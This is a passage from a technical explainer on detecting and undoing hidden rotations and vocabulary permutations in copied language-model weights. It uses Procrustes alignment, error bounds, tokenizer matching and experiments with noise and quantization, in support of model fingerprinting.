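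The model's predictions also depend on those low-variance directions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) compressed the final residual stream of six models and found that each needed 70–90% of its dimensions to stay within 5% of its original perplexity (a measure of prediction error). In GPT-2 small, keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that GPT-2's output is about equally sensitive to changes in all 768 directions, although two of them hold 90% of the variance after block 3. A rotation that is correct only in the high-variance directions therefore fails on the layer weights.

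Before the first layer, even a long batch can have too few independent activations. Without added position vectors, each activation is its token's embedding row, so a batch with 500 distinct tokens has at most 500 independent rows, however long it is. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with d = 512, using one batch of text per pair. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy then reconstructed 85–99% of the variance in another copy's rotated activations. The worst results came from the activations before the first layer, which McCann describes as extremely low-rank. These scores weight each direction by its variance, so they are a poor test of how well the rotation aligns low-variance directions.

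### Choosing the probe text and the layers

If the copy's embedding table is missing, the investigator can use the error formula to choose probe data. The investigator runs the text through the reference model, computes the eigenvalues L_i at each layer, and adds up 1/(L_i + L_j) over all planes. The estimate is most accurate at the layer where s² times this sum is smallest. This takes little computation, and only measuring the noise level s requires access to the copy.

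No layer is best for every model. Quemy found that 90% of the variance at the final layer lies in 2 of 768 directions for GPT-2 small, 309 of 512 for Pythia-70m, and 335 of 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction holds that much, so the final layer is a much better source of paired data than the middle for this model. For GPT-2, neither is good. *DOTResize* (2025) compared two models with d = 4,096 and found that Mistral 7B needs far fewer directions than Llama 3.1 8B to hold 99% of the variance in many early layers, so an early layer that works for Llama may be a poor choice for Mistral.

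Leaving out the first position of each text is easy and can help. Delisle and Tan report that it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-7B it had almost no effect, and the share stayed at 99.7%. Another option is to divide each activation vector by its length before the fit. Rotation preserves length, so the pairs remain valid, and a few enormous vectors can no longer dominate M. Dividing by length doesn't help if the same direction dominates at every position.

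Since every layer shares R, the investigator can also scale the activations from several layers to similar size and add the resulting matrices M. This helps because a plane that is weak at one layer may be stronger at another. But rows from different layers at the same position are correlated, so ten layers do not count as ten times the data.

The text should be varied and contain many rare words. Quemy found that common tokens in GPT-2 typically needed only 8 dimensions for a good prediction, while rare tokens needed more than 128. This suggests that text of mostly common words covers many directions poorly. A few positions from each of many documents, including program code and text in several languages, are better than one long book.

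To judge the fit, the investigator should remove the dominant direction from both models' held-out activations, then measure the similarity of what remains. The investigator can compute this direction from the reference model and map it to the copy with R̂.

### Bounds for errors that are not random

Rounding, fine-tuning and deliberate tampering can all produce systematic errors, which extra rows do not average away. For example, if someone hiding the rotation R turned the whole table by a further small rotation P, the estimate would be R P however many rows there were.

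A simple bound holds for any pattern. Because R̂ fits at least as well as R, the distance between E R̂ and E' is at most ‖N‖, the total size of the error. The distance between E R̂ and E R is then at most 2‖N‖. Dividing by the smallest singular value of E gives

‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ 2‖N‖/√L_d

where L_d is the smallest eigenvalue of EᵀE. For evenly spread rows, this means a loss of at most 2(s/t)², where s is now the root-mean-square size of the errors. Errors of 5% can therefore cost at most 0.005, whatever their pattern. Random errors of that size would cost far less, because their effect shrinks with n.

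Söderkvist derived a sharper bound for small errors. If the two tables match exactly before the error is added, it is approximately

‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ √2 ‖N‖/√(L_{d−1} + L_d)

For evenly spread rows, this is half the simple bound and limits the loss to about (s/t)²/2. Söderkvist also showed that the worst case can occur when the whole error falls in the plane of the two weakest directions. The bound is looser if the tables did not match perfectly to begin with. The theorem covers pure rotations, and it extends to reflections if ‖N‖ is smaller than √L_d. With d = 4,096 and evenly spread rows, that condition limits the errors to 1.6% of the signal, however many rows there are. The theorem is useful for light rounding but does not cover the heavier noise in the table above.

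Other results start from dot products and do not assume that a true rotation exists. A rotation leaves all dot products between rows unchanged, so E'E'ᵀ = E Eᵀ for an exact copy. Let Δ be the total size of the difference, ‖E'E'ᵀ − E Eᵀ‖. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, prove that if E has full rank and Δ ≤ L_d/2, then

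‖E R̂ − E'‖ ≤ (1 + √2) Δ/√L_d

They also give an example in which the error does grow as 1/√L_d, so the dependence on the weakest direction is not just a by-product of their proof.

Maystre and colleagues removed both conditions. They prove that

‖E R̂ − E'‖ ≤ (2d)^(1/4) √Δ

for any two tables of the same size, centred or not. If the dot products differ by δ on average (in root mean square), the mean squared distance between matching rows after alignment is at most √(2d) δ. Nearly equal dot products therefore guarantee a rotation that aligns the tables closely. No better bound of this form is possible: Maystre and colleagues construct tables that reach it exactly, in which pairs of identical vectors in one table correspond to pairs of opposite vectors in the other.

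In high dimensions, the dot products must be very nearly equal for the bound to be informative. With rows of length 1 and d = 4,096, the dot products of two unrelated random tables differ by only about 0.022, because random vectors are almost perpendicular. The bound on the mean squared distance is then 2, which is what one would expect without any alignment, so δ must be well below 0.022.

Maystre and colleagues compare their bound with that of Arias-Castro and colleagues while keeping the smallest singular value fixed as rows are added, and argue that theirs is much tighter when there are many rows. In a table that covers all directions evenly, however, this value grows with √n, and the older bound is tighter wherever its condition on Δ holds. At the edge of that range, with d = 4,096 and rows of length 1, the older bound limits the mean squared distance to about 0.0004, compared with 0.011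 for the newer one. The newer bound is more useful for activations, because their weakest directions often have almost no variance.

Both dot-product results bound the distance between E R̂ and E', but not the distance between R̂ and a planted rotation. A rotation can align the rows closely and still be wrong in directions where the rows have only small components. Converting a bound on the fit into a bound on the error in R̂ again requires dividing by √L_d, so the weakest direction limits how accurate any of these bounds can guarantee R̂ to be.

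## Permuted vocabularies and changed tokenizers

Procrustes alignment requires knowing which row of E' corresponds to which row of E. The previous sections assumed that both tables list the same tokens in the same order. But token numbers are as arbitrary as coordinates. Anyone can apply the same reordering to the rows of the embedding table, the columns of the unembedding and the entries of the tokenizer file without changing the text the model produces. A developer can also replace the tokenizer and retrain the model to use the new one.

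### What mispaired rows do to the estimate

If the rows of E' are in random order, each entry of M = EᵀE' is a sum of products of unrelated numbers. In centred tables these products average to zero, so M is noise and its polar factor is close to a random rotation. The fit then looks like that of two unrelated tables. One extra token at the start of the vocabulary is enough to cause this, because it moves every later row down by one, and pairing by row number then mismatches them all.

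A few wrong pairs do little harm. Suppose a share f of the rows have random partners and the rest have the right ones. The correct pairs contribute about (1 − f) EᵀE R to M, while the wrong pairs contribute noise that grows only with the square root of their number. For evenly spread rows, the small-angle calculation of the previous section gives a loss of normalised trace of about

f d/(4 n (1 − f)²)

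With 128,000 rows and d = 4,096, the loss is 0.001 if 10% of the pairs are wrong and 0.016 if half of them are.

A matching algorithm tends to confuse similar rows, so its mistakes are not random. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for this case when the rows are Gaussian. The squared error of the rotation is at most a constant times the mean squared distance between the rows the algorithm picked and the correct ones, plus terms for the noise and the limited number of rows. Swapping two nearly identical rows therefore adds almost nothing to the bound.

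### Matching by strings or by text

The simplest remedy is to match tokens by their strings instead of their numbers. A usable model comes with a tokenizer file that lists the string for each token number, and anyone who renumbers the vocabulary has to renumber this file in the same way, or the model will read the wrong tokens. The investigator looks up each string in both files and pairs the corresponding rows. Different tokenizers may mark a leading space with different special characters, so it is safer to convert every token to raw bytes before matching.

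The investigator can also run both models on the same text and pair their activations. Every position matches if the token IDs were only renumbered, but only some do if the tokenizers split text differently. For example, one tokenizer might split "unbelievable story" into "un", "believable" and " story", and the other into "unbeliev", "able" and " story". Both end a token after "unbelievable" and after " story", so at those points both models have processed the same characters and their activations form valid pairs. Activations from before the first layer are unsuitable here because they contain only the last token ("believable" in one model, "able" in the other).

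Neither remedy works if the tokenizer is missing and the model accepts only token numbers. Some privacy schemes create this situation deliberately. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at ByteDance in which the client secretly renumbers the vocabulary, uploads the altered model, and then exchanges only the new numbers with the server. Renumbering alone would be weak protection, because the server could count how often each number occurs and compare the counts with ordinary word frequencies, a threat that Lin and colleagues list. The original order can also be recovered from the weights, as the next subsections explain. The system therefore adds Gaussian noise and multiplies the weights by secret invertible matrices. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy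 by at most 3.5%, and the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. According to *DeepInvert* (2026), a paper on attacks against such schemes, designers usually combine vocabulary permutation with other obfuscation.

### Recovering the rotation when the order is unknown

Let P be an unknown permutation matrix, which reorders rows, so that E' = P E R. Since PᵀP = I,

E'ᵀE' = RᵀEᵀPᵀP E R = Rᵀ(EᵀE)R

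The permutation has dropped out. The matrices EᵀE and E'ᵀE' have the same eigenvalues, and R carries the eigenvectors of one to those of the other. Let the columns of A be the eigenvectors of EᵀE, and the columns of B those of E'ᵀE', both sorted by eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are different, then

R = A D Bᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. The signs are unknown because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. This leaves 2^d candidates. Even and colleagues left a published version of the eigenvector method out of their experiments because its running time grows at least as fast as 2^d.

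Third moments, which are sums of products of three entries, settle the signs without a search. Multiply each row x of E by its squared length and add up the results:

v = Σ ‖x‖² x

The order of the rows doesn't affect the sum, and rotation doesn't affect the lengths, so the same sum for E' is v' = v R. For each i, the investigator compares the component of v along the i-th eigenvector in A with the component of v' along the i-th eigenvector in B. The i-th entry of D is +1 if the two components have the same sign and −1 otherwise.

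For example, let E have the rows (3, 0), (−1, 3), (−1, −1) and (−1, −2). Rotating them by 90 degrees and shuffling them gives a table E' with the rows (1, −1), (0, 3), (2, −1) and (−3, −1). Ordinary Procrustes on these mispaired rows gives a rotation of −27 degrees. The second moments are

EᵀE = [[12, 0], [0, 14]] and E'ᵀE' = [[14, 0], [0, 12]]

so R sends the first axis to the second (eigenvalue 12) and the second axis to the first (eigenvalue 14), each up to sign. The weighted sums are v = (10, 18) and v' = (−18, 10). The 10 keeps its sign and the 18 changes it, so R has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the 90-degree rotation.

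Once R is known, the investigator can rotate E, find the nearest row of E' for each token, and run ordinary Procrustes on these pairs. This works even if many of the pairs are wrong, as the formula for wrong pairs shows.

The layers provide further equations of the same kind, which can help resolve ambiguities left by the embedding table. For an input matrix, W_in' W_in'ᵀ = Rᵀ(W_in W_inᵀ)R, whatever the order of the neurons. Two directions with nearly equal eigenvalues in the embedding table can usually be told apart in some layer. The off-diagonal entries of W_in W_inᵀ, written in the eigenvector basis, also show which signs in D agree.

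### Close eigenvalues and noise

If the eigenvalues L_i and L_j are equal, every direction in the plane of the two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and the second moments give no information about how R turns that plane. If they are merely close, a little noise has the same effect. Noise of standard deviation s changes the off-diagonal entry (i, j) of E'ᵀE' by an amount with variance of about s²(L_i + L_j), and the eigenvectors turn by that amount divided by the gap L_i − L_j. The variance of the angle error is therefore about

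s²(L_i + L_j)/(L_i − L_j)²

compared with s²/(L_i + L_j) when the pairs are known. For two eigenvalues that differ by 1%, the typical error is about 200 times as large.

In high dimensions, many eigenvalues have to lie close together. If 4,096 eigenvalues cover a range from 1 to 100 in equal ratios, for example, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by only about 0.1%. With 128,000 rows, noise at 1% of the signal lowers the normalised trace by about 0.01, whereas with known pairs the same table could tolerate noise at half the signal or more.

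Evenly spread rows are ideal when the pairs are known but are the worst case otherwise. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* that for Gaussian rows, all d eigenvalues bunch together when n is much larger than d, and the odd moments average to zero, so the signs become unreliable too. Real embedding tables are uneven and skewed, which helps. Still, the method is mainly useful for copies altered only by the rotation and the renumbering, or as a starting point for better estimates.

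### Row lengths as token signatures

An even simpler way to match the rows of an unaltered table is to sort both tables by row length and pair the rows in that order. This works if all the lengths are different, because rotation preserves the length of every row. When Yukhimchuk and colleagues tried this as an attack on their own privacy scheme, it identified nearly 100% of the tokens as long as the client had not fine-tuned the embedding table.

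After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, the same attack identified 0.0% of the tokens in all four models tested (Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of GPT-2), even when a match anywhere in the attacker's 100 best guesses counted. The learning rate was deliberately high, to move the weights far from the public ones, so gentler fine-tuning may leave more of the signal.

Lengths are fragile signatures because a single number must distinguish every token in the vocabulary. If 128,000 lengths are spread over a range of 40% of the typical length, neighbouring lengths differ by about three parts in a million. With d = 4,096, noise at 1% of the signal changes a length by about 160 parts in a million, enough to move it past roughly 50 others. The ranking stays roughly right, so length can narrow down the candidates for each token. Yukhimchuk and colleagues also describe a richer signature, the attention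 scores that a token produces when the model processes it alone (144 numbers in GPT-2 Small), but fine-tuning distorts these scores too.

### Estimating the order and the rotation together

With noisy tables, the natural approach is to look for the permutation and the rotation that fit best together:

minimise ‖P E R − E'‖² over all permutations P and all orthogonal R

Even and colleagues study this as the Procrustes-Wasserstein problem. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one cloud of points has to move to become another. If P is known, it is easy to find R by ordinary Procrustes. If R is known, it is also easy to find P, because this is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time proportional to n³. No efficient exact method is known for finding both together.

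Most practical methods alternate between matching rows and solving for the rotation, and the result depends on where they start. If they start from a random rotation, the nearest rows are unlikely to be correct matches, so the next rotation is no better. Ping-Pong, an algorithm by Even and colleagues, finds a starting point by letting each row match partly to several others, which makes the search for P a convex problem. It then alternates from that solution. In their experiments it mostly outperformed an earlier method by Grave and colleagues (2019), but those experiments used at most 200 points. For a vocabulary of 128,000, the table of partial matches alone would have about 16 billion entries.

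Grave's method scales to large vocabularies because each step matches only a small random batch of rows from each table. According to Even and colleagues, however, two small batches may have almost no tokens in common. With 128,000 tokens and batches of 500, the expected overlap is about two tokens, so a single step provides little information about the true order.

Theorists have also worked out how much noise the problem can tolerate, mostly for Gaussian rows. Even and colleagues prove that the best joint fit correctly pairs at least a fraction 1 − 60(s/t)² of the rows, where s/t is the ratio of noise to signal, if n and d are large enough for the other error terms to be small. This bound is above zero only when the noise is below 13% of the signal, and it guarantees 99% correct pairs only when the noise is below 1.3%. It also applies only to the best joint fit, which may take impossibly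 long to find.

In July 2026, Niu and colleagues greatly improved on this with an algorithm that recovers the whole permutation in polynomial time whenever more than 58% of the variance in E' comes from E, which allows noise of up to 85% of the signal. Earlier efficient methods needed the noise to shrink towards zero as the tables grew. The algorithm gives each row a signature made of weighted counts of small tree-shaped patterns that connect it to other rows, then matches rows with similar signatures. They don't specify the exponent in its running time, so the result is more a proof that the task is feasible than a tool for a real vocabulary.

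With unlimited computing time, far more noise would be tolerable. Niu and colleagues prove that the correct order can be found even if the signal's share of the variance shrinks towards zero as the tables grow. However, they cite an earlier theorem that almost complete recovery requires a share of at least about 2 log(n)/d, even if the rotation is already known. For n = 128,000 and d = 4,096, this minimum is 0.6%, which corresponds to noise about 13 times as large as the signal. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can get close to this minimum.

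Once most rows have a partner, one step of their method identifies each remaining row by its dot products with the matched rows. This works because rotation leaves dot products unchanged. An investigator who is certain about some tokens, for example from word frequencies, can easily use them as seeds to match the others in the same way.

### A new tokenizer

If the developer has replaced the tokenizer, many rows have no partner. The two vocabularies still share single bytes, common words and frequent word parts such as "-tion". Zhang and Goldstein compute M from the shared tokens only. This requires at least d shared tokens. Many more are desirable because the same string can be used differently in the two models. For example, the token "take" is used differently in a vocabulary that also has a token for "taken".

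A new embedding table is related to the old one through the layers, which still read the residual stream in the old coordinates. Training therefore has to give each new row a vector that these layers can use.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They discarded its embedding table and switched to the 50,277-token tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older open model. The new table had 50,304 rows, including padding, and every entry started at zero. They kept all the other weights and trained the whole model on 12.05 billion tokens of web text, with a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell to zero.

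At each checkpoint they computed the polar factor and searched for the reordering of the 896 coordinates (channels) that gave it the largest trace. Nobody had rotated this model or reordered its channels, so the correct answer was to leave every channel in place. The last column counts the channels that the search placed correctly.

| Training tokens (billions) | Trace | Trace divided by 896 | Correctly matched channels |
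| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 0.11 | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 0.20 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 0.28 | 896 |
| 6.55 | 296.1 | 0.33 | 896 |
| 8.19 | 316.8 | 0.35 | 896 |
| 9.83 | 324.3 | 0.36 | 896 |
| 11.47 | 325.8 | 0.36 | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 0.36 | 896 |

The first trace is weak evidence of a link, because searching over so many reorderings would produce a trace of roughly 90 even from a random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein's significance test detected no link at the first checkpoint. But 110 correct channels are far more than the one or so expected by chance, so the new table had already begun to align with the old one. From the second checkpoint on, the test was overwhelmingly significant.

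The trace levels off at about 326, but retraining may be able to reach a higher value. The learning rate was close to zero by then, so the table had almost stopped changing. This was also a single run on a small model. More training or a different schedule could have given a higher or lower value.

### Detecting a rotation and undoing it

A normalised trace of 0.36 is easily enough to detect a link, because the unnormalised trace is 326, while a random rotation would have a trace of about 1. But R̂ is a poor estimate of the rotation, because it typically maps a direction to one about 69 degrees away from the correct direction.

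This inaccuracy did not affect the result of the experiment, because the hidden rotation was a reordering of the coordinates. Reorderings are far enough apart that a rough estimate can identify the right one, and rounding R̂ to the nearest reordering recovered all 896 channels exactly. Rounding cannot recover a dense rotation, because other rotations lie arbitrarily close to it.

If a concealer applied a dense rotation to the retrained model, the normalised trace would still be 0.36, but the investigator could not compute it without knowing the true rotation. R̂ would look like a random rotation, and the search for a reordering would find nothing. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their embedding test can miss a relationship in this case. To address this, they keep the unrounded estimate and use it to compare the layers.

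A rough estimate is good enough for that purpose. If the layers have changed little and their weights are spread evenly over all directions, an input matrix rotated back with R̂ should have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with the original. For a single MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with its 4.4 million entries, the similarity expected by chance is only about 0.0005.

The layers can then improve the estimate. Even if the concealer has shuffled the neurons, each one should have a similarity of around 0.36 with its true partner, while the best of its 4,863 wrong partners would typically reach only about 0.12. The investigator can therefore match the neurons and use their weight vectors as new paired rows. The MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B supply about 350,000 pairs, or 390 per dimension. These pairs should match much more closely than the embedding rows, because retraining only adjusted the layers,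 whereas the embedding table was learned from scratch. A second Procrustes fit on them should bring the normalised trace close to 1. Zhang and Goldstein's published algorithm doesn't include this second fit, so it still needs to be tested on a retrained model.

### How much geometry different models share

Fitting on shared tokens assumes that two models arrange those tokens similarly. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured how far this holds within three model families: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They picked the same 20,000 tokens in each model of a family, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens, and correlated the resulting tables across models. This comparison needs no alignment, because rotation doesn't change cosine similarities, and it works for models of different widths.

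Most correlations within a family were high. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions always had a correlation close to 1, so ordinary fine-tuning barely changes how tokens are arranged relative to one another. This is compatible with row lengths failing to identify tokens after fine-tuning. Identifying a token by its row length alone requires that length to stay the same to within a few parts in a million, and changes of that size barely affect a correlation over 20,000 tokens.

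The Gemma 2 models were an exception, with low correlations with each other. The Llama 3 models that have separate embedding and unembedding tables (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) were another, because only their unembeddings matched well across sizes. If two models' input embeddings fit poorly, their unembeddings are therefore also worth trying.

The Llama models' tables may be similar partly because the models share ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein list the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 as pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The GPT-2 models are better evidence that separate training runs arrive at similar arrangements, since none of the four sizes is reported to have inherited weights from another.

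Lee and colleagues also found local similarities: when they wrote each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, the weights for most tokens were nearly the same in different models of a family. The exceptions may be tokens that hardly ever occurred in training, whose vectors are probably still close to their random starting values. Such vectors only add noise to a fit between separately trained models.

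*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the shared geometry. In its simplified model of training, the statistics of the text determine the word vectors except for a rotation. The embedding tables of two models trained separately on similar text would then differ mainly by a rotation, as those of a model and its disguised copy do.

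## Experiments with noise and quantization

Someone hiding a copied model can add random noise to its rotated weights, and people routinely round weights to fewer bits to run models on modest hardware. The error formula should predict how much either change affects the estimated rotation.

### Gaussian noise in the embedding table

Zhang and Goldstein added Gaussian noise to the embedding tables of Qwen3-0.6B-Base (d = 1,024) and Llama 3.2 3B (d = 3,072). A noise level of 1 means the noise has the same root-mean-square size as the table's entries. At each level they computed the trace of the polar factor, two other similarity measures, and two measures of how well the model still worked.

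One rival is cosine similarity, which an earlier fingerprinting method called HuRef uses. The other is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which a method called REEF applies to activations. In its linear form, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are centred tables of paired vectors. This equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. It is 1 if Y is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of X, and rotating either table leaves it unchanged.

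LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The "formula" column gives the normalised trace that the error formula predicts for evenly spread rows.

| Model | Noise level | Normalised trace | Formula | Cosine similarity | CKA | LAMBADA perplexity | MMLU (%) |
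| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.6 | 50.4 |
| | 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.99998 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 11.0 | 49.7 |
| | 0.3 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.958 | 0.973 | 24.7 | 40.0 |
| | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.707 | 0.582 | 31,412 | 27.1 |
| | 3 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.316 | 0.291 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 54.1 |
| | 0.1 | 0.99992 | 0.99994 | 0.995 | 0.9986 | 3.98 | 53.7 |
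| | 0.3 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 | 0.958 | 0.985 | 4.36 | 51.3 |
| | 1 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 37.9 | 26.0 |
| | 3 | 0.931 | 0.946 | 0.316 | 0.455 | 5 × 10¹² | 24.9 |

Noise alone is a poor way to hide a rotation. At noise level 1, both models score close to chance on MMLU, but the estimated rotation is off by only about 4 degrees for a typical direction in Qwen and 7 degrees in Llama. Anyone hiding a rotation in a usable model has to stay near level 0.3 or below, where the trace loss is under 0.001.

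The trace looks better than the alternatives in the results table partly because it measures only the error in R̂. The cosine similarities include all the noise, since they equal 1/√(1 + level²), the value given by directly comparing the clean and noisy tables. In a real case, an investigator would have to use the held-out fit, which would be about 0.29 for Llama at level 3. That is still far above chance, since two unrelated, evenly spread tables would typically score about 0.0002 with a tenth of the rows held out.

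### Why the measured loss is slightly larger than predicted

The formula predicts a loss of d/(4n) times the squared noise level. At noise level 1, the predicted loss is 0.0017 for Qwen, which has 151,936 rows, and 0.0060 for Llama, which has 128,256.

The loss grows with the square of the noise level. Llama's trace falls short of its maximum of 3,072 by 0.23, 2.12, 23.56 and 212.36 at the four levels. Dividing each shortfall by the squared level gives 23 for the first, to two significant digits, and 23.6 for the other three. The small-angle approximation holds even at level 3 because the typical error in each plane is still less than half a degree.

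The measured losses are larger than the predicted ones by a constant factor, about 1.18 for Qwen and 1.28 for Llama, probably because the eigenvalues are uneven. For a given sum of eigenvalues, the average of 1/(L_i + L_j) is smallest when they are all equal, so any unevenness increases the loss. Modest unevenness is enough to produce factors of this size. If half of the eigenvalues were three times as large as the other half, the factor would be 1.17, and with a ratio of four it would be 1.28. A single direction that held 22% of the table's squared length would also give 1.28.

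Zhang and Goldstein don't report the eigenvalues, and the trace alone isn't enough to tell which pattern is right. Anyone with the weights could check by putting the eigenvalues of EᵀE into the general formula. Under either pattern, these embedding tables are close to ideal for Procrustes alignment.

### What the noise experiment leaves untested

Zhang and Goldstein did not plant a rotation, but the traces still apply to rotated copies because, with Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the estimate does not depend on the planted rotation. However, their significance test can miss a dense rotation.

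The experiment also left the layers unchanged, so it doesn't show how noise would affect the layer comparison that follows the estimate. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested how noise affects fingerprints computed from the layer weights. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0001 changed the fingerprint scores for models with a shared base by less than 0.02. The noise had a larger effect on models that only belong to the same series, and one score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03. None of these fingerprints estimates a rotation of the residual stream, so the neuron-matching step still needs its own test.

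The damage may also depend on the models' design. Both use one table for embedding and unembedding, so the noise probably distorted the output scores directly as well as the input. A model with separate tables might tolerate more noise in its input table, but the investigator could then estimate R from the unembedding table instead. The experiment did not test systematic distortions.

### Rounding as noise

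Quantization stores each weight as a small integer times a step size. A symmetric 4-bit grid typically uses the integers from −7 to 7. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the mean squared rounding error is the squared step divided by 12. *SiLQ* (Esser, McKinstry and colleagues, 2025), an IBM paper on training quantized models, uses the same approximation to choose step sizes.

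Suppose the entries of the rotated table are roughly Gaussian and the grid extends four standard deviations to each side. The 4-bit step is then 4/7 ≈ 0.57 standard deviations, and the typical error is 0.57/√12 ≈ 0.16. With d = 4,096 and 128,256 rows, the error formula gives a trace loss of

4,096 · 0.16² / (4 · 128,256) ≈ 0.0002

The same calculation for other formats gives the following results. These are predictions for evenly spread rows, not measurements.

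| Format | Step (standard deviations) | Noise relative to signal | Predicted trace loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bfloat16 | varies with the size of the entry | 0.0015 | 0.00000002 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.0000007 |
| 4-bit integer | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| 3-bit integer | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.001 |

Bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers release many models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so its rounding error is proportional to the size of the number. Even storing only the sign of each entry would leave enough information to recover the rotation. For Gaussian entries, storing only signs acts like adding noise at about 0.76 times the signal, which causes a trace loss of roughly 0.005.

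Rounding is much more harmful if the order of the rows is unknown and the investigator must match eigenvectors instead. In the example of the previous section, even 8-bit rounding would cause a loss of about 0.01. The errors of 4-bit rounding are 18 times as large as those of 8-bit rounding and would make the eigenvector estimate largely useless.

### Outliers, and why quantization tools rotate models

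Assuming a four-standard-deviation grid underestimates the quantization error for a table with outlier coordinates. Jokar (2026) explains in the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that low-bit formats share one scale across a group of values, so one very large value forces a coarse grid on all the others. If one coordinate is 20 times as large as the rest, the 4-bit step becomes 2.9 times the typical entry, and about 85% of the ordinary entries round to zero. The same kind of calculation gives a loss of about 0.007, so the rotation could still be recovered, though the model would probably no longer be usable.

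Quantization tools often rotate the residual stream before rounding because a random rotation spreads each outlier over all coordinates. For d = 4,096, the largest entry of a vector can be up to 64 times the vector's root-mean-square entry, but after a random rotation it is usually about four times as large. The four-standard-deviation grid is therefore realistic for a rotated table. A concealer who rotates a model before rounding it makes the rounding errors smaller, which makes the rotation easier to recover.

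*QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, orthogonal matrices whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. With these rotations, simple rounding to 6 or 8 bits caused no loss in Llama 2 models, and a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its performance on tasks with no examples in the prompt. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotations instead. On a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, averaged 35.5% on eight reasoning tasks. SpinQuant averaged 61.0% with only the rotations that can be folded into the weights, and 71.0% with additional rotations that run during inference.

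Newer methods differ mainly in how they choose the rotation. *OptRot* (2025) chooses it to reduce outliers in the weights and uses no text data. *ConQuR* (2026), *PrismQuant* (2026) and *LIRQuant* (2026) apply one rotation to the whole residual stream and add more rotations inside the blocks.

Those extra rotations affect the layer comparison. ConQuR, for example, applies one to the values inside attention and another just before the MLP's output matrix, W_out. The second mixes the neurons' outputs, so the rows of W_out no longer correspond one to one to the original's. The investigator can instead compare W_outᵀ W_out, which a rotation on the neuron side doesn't change. The MLP's input matrices still have separate neurons, because a general rotation cannot pass through the activation function.

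### Measurements on quantized models

Esser and colleagues made the measurement closest to the rounding calculation. They quantized IBM's Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4-bit weights with SpinQuant and compared each layer matrix with the original after folding the normalization gains. The distance remaining after the best Procrustes fit measured the change in the weights that rotation could not explain. On average, rotation accounted for 90% of the change, and they attribute the rest to rounding and clipping.

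This agrees well with the calculation. A dense rotation moves a matrix by about √2 times its size, and 4-bit rounding adds an error of about 0.16 times its size, part of which the fit absorbs. The predicted share is therefore roughly 90%.

Esser and colleagues also measured a version they had trained to work with 4-bit weights and never rotated. Rotation explained 43% of its weight changes, but this doesn't mean that training had rotated anything, because each fit used a single matrix with no held-out data and could absorb random changes too. If the changes were small and random, a fitted rotation would be expected to explain about 29% of them for a square matrix and around 60% for an MLP matrix with three times as many neurons as dimensions. They conclude that rotation-based methods could not find a similar solution, and the overfitting strengthens that conclusion.

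Their experiment kept the embedding table in 16-bit precision and did not test the accuracy of R̂ on it. They also fitted each matrix separately and left out the value and output matrices of attention, because SpinQuant rotates those on both sides. A direct test would be easy, because Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) announced official SpinQuant versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with 8-bit embeddings and 4-bit layer weights in groups of 32 that share a scale. The unquantized originals are public, so anyone can estimate the rotation from the embeddings and check it on the layers.

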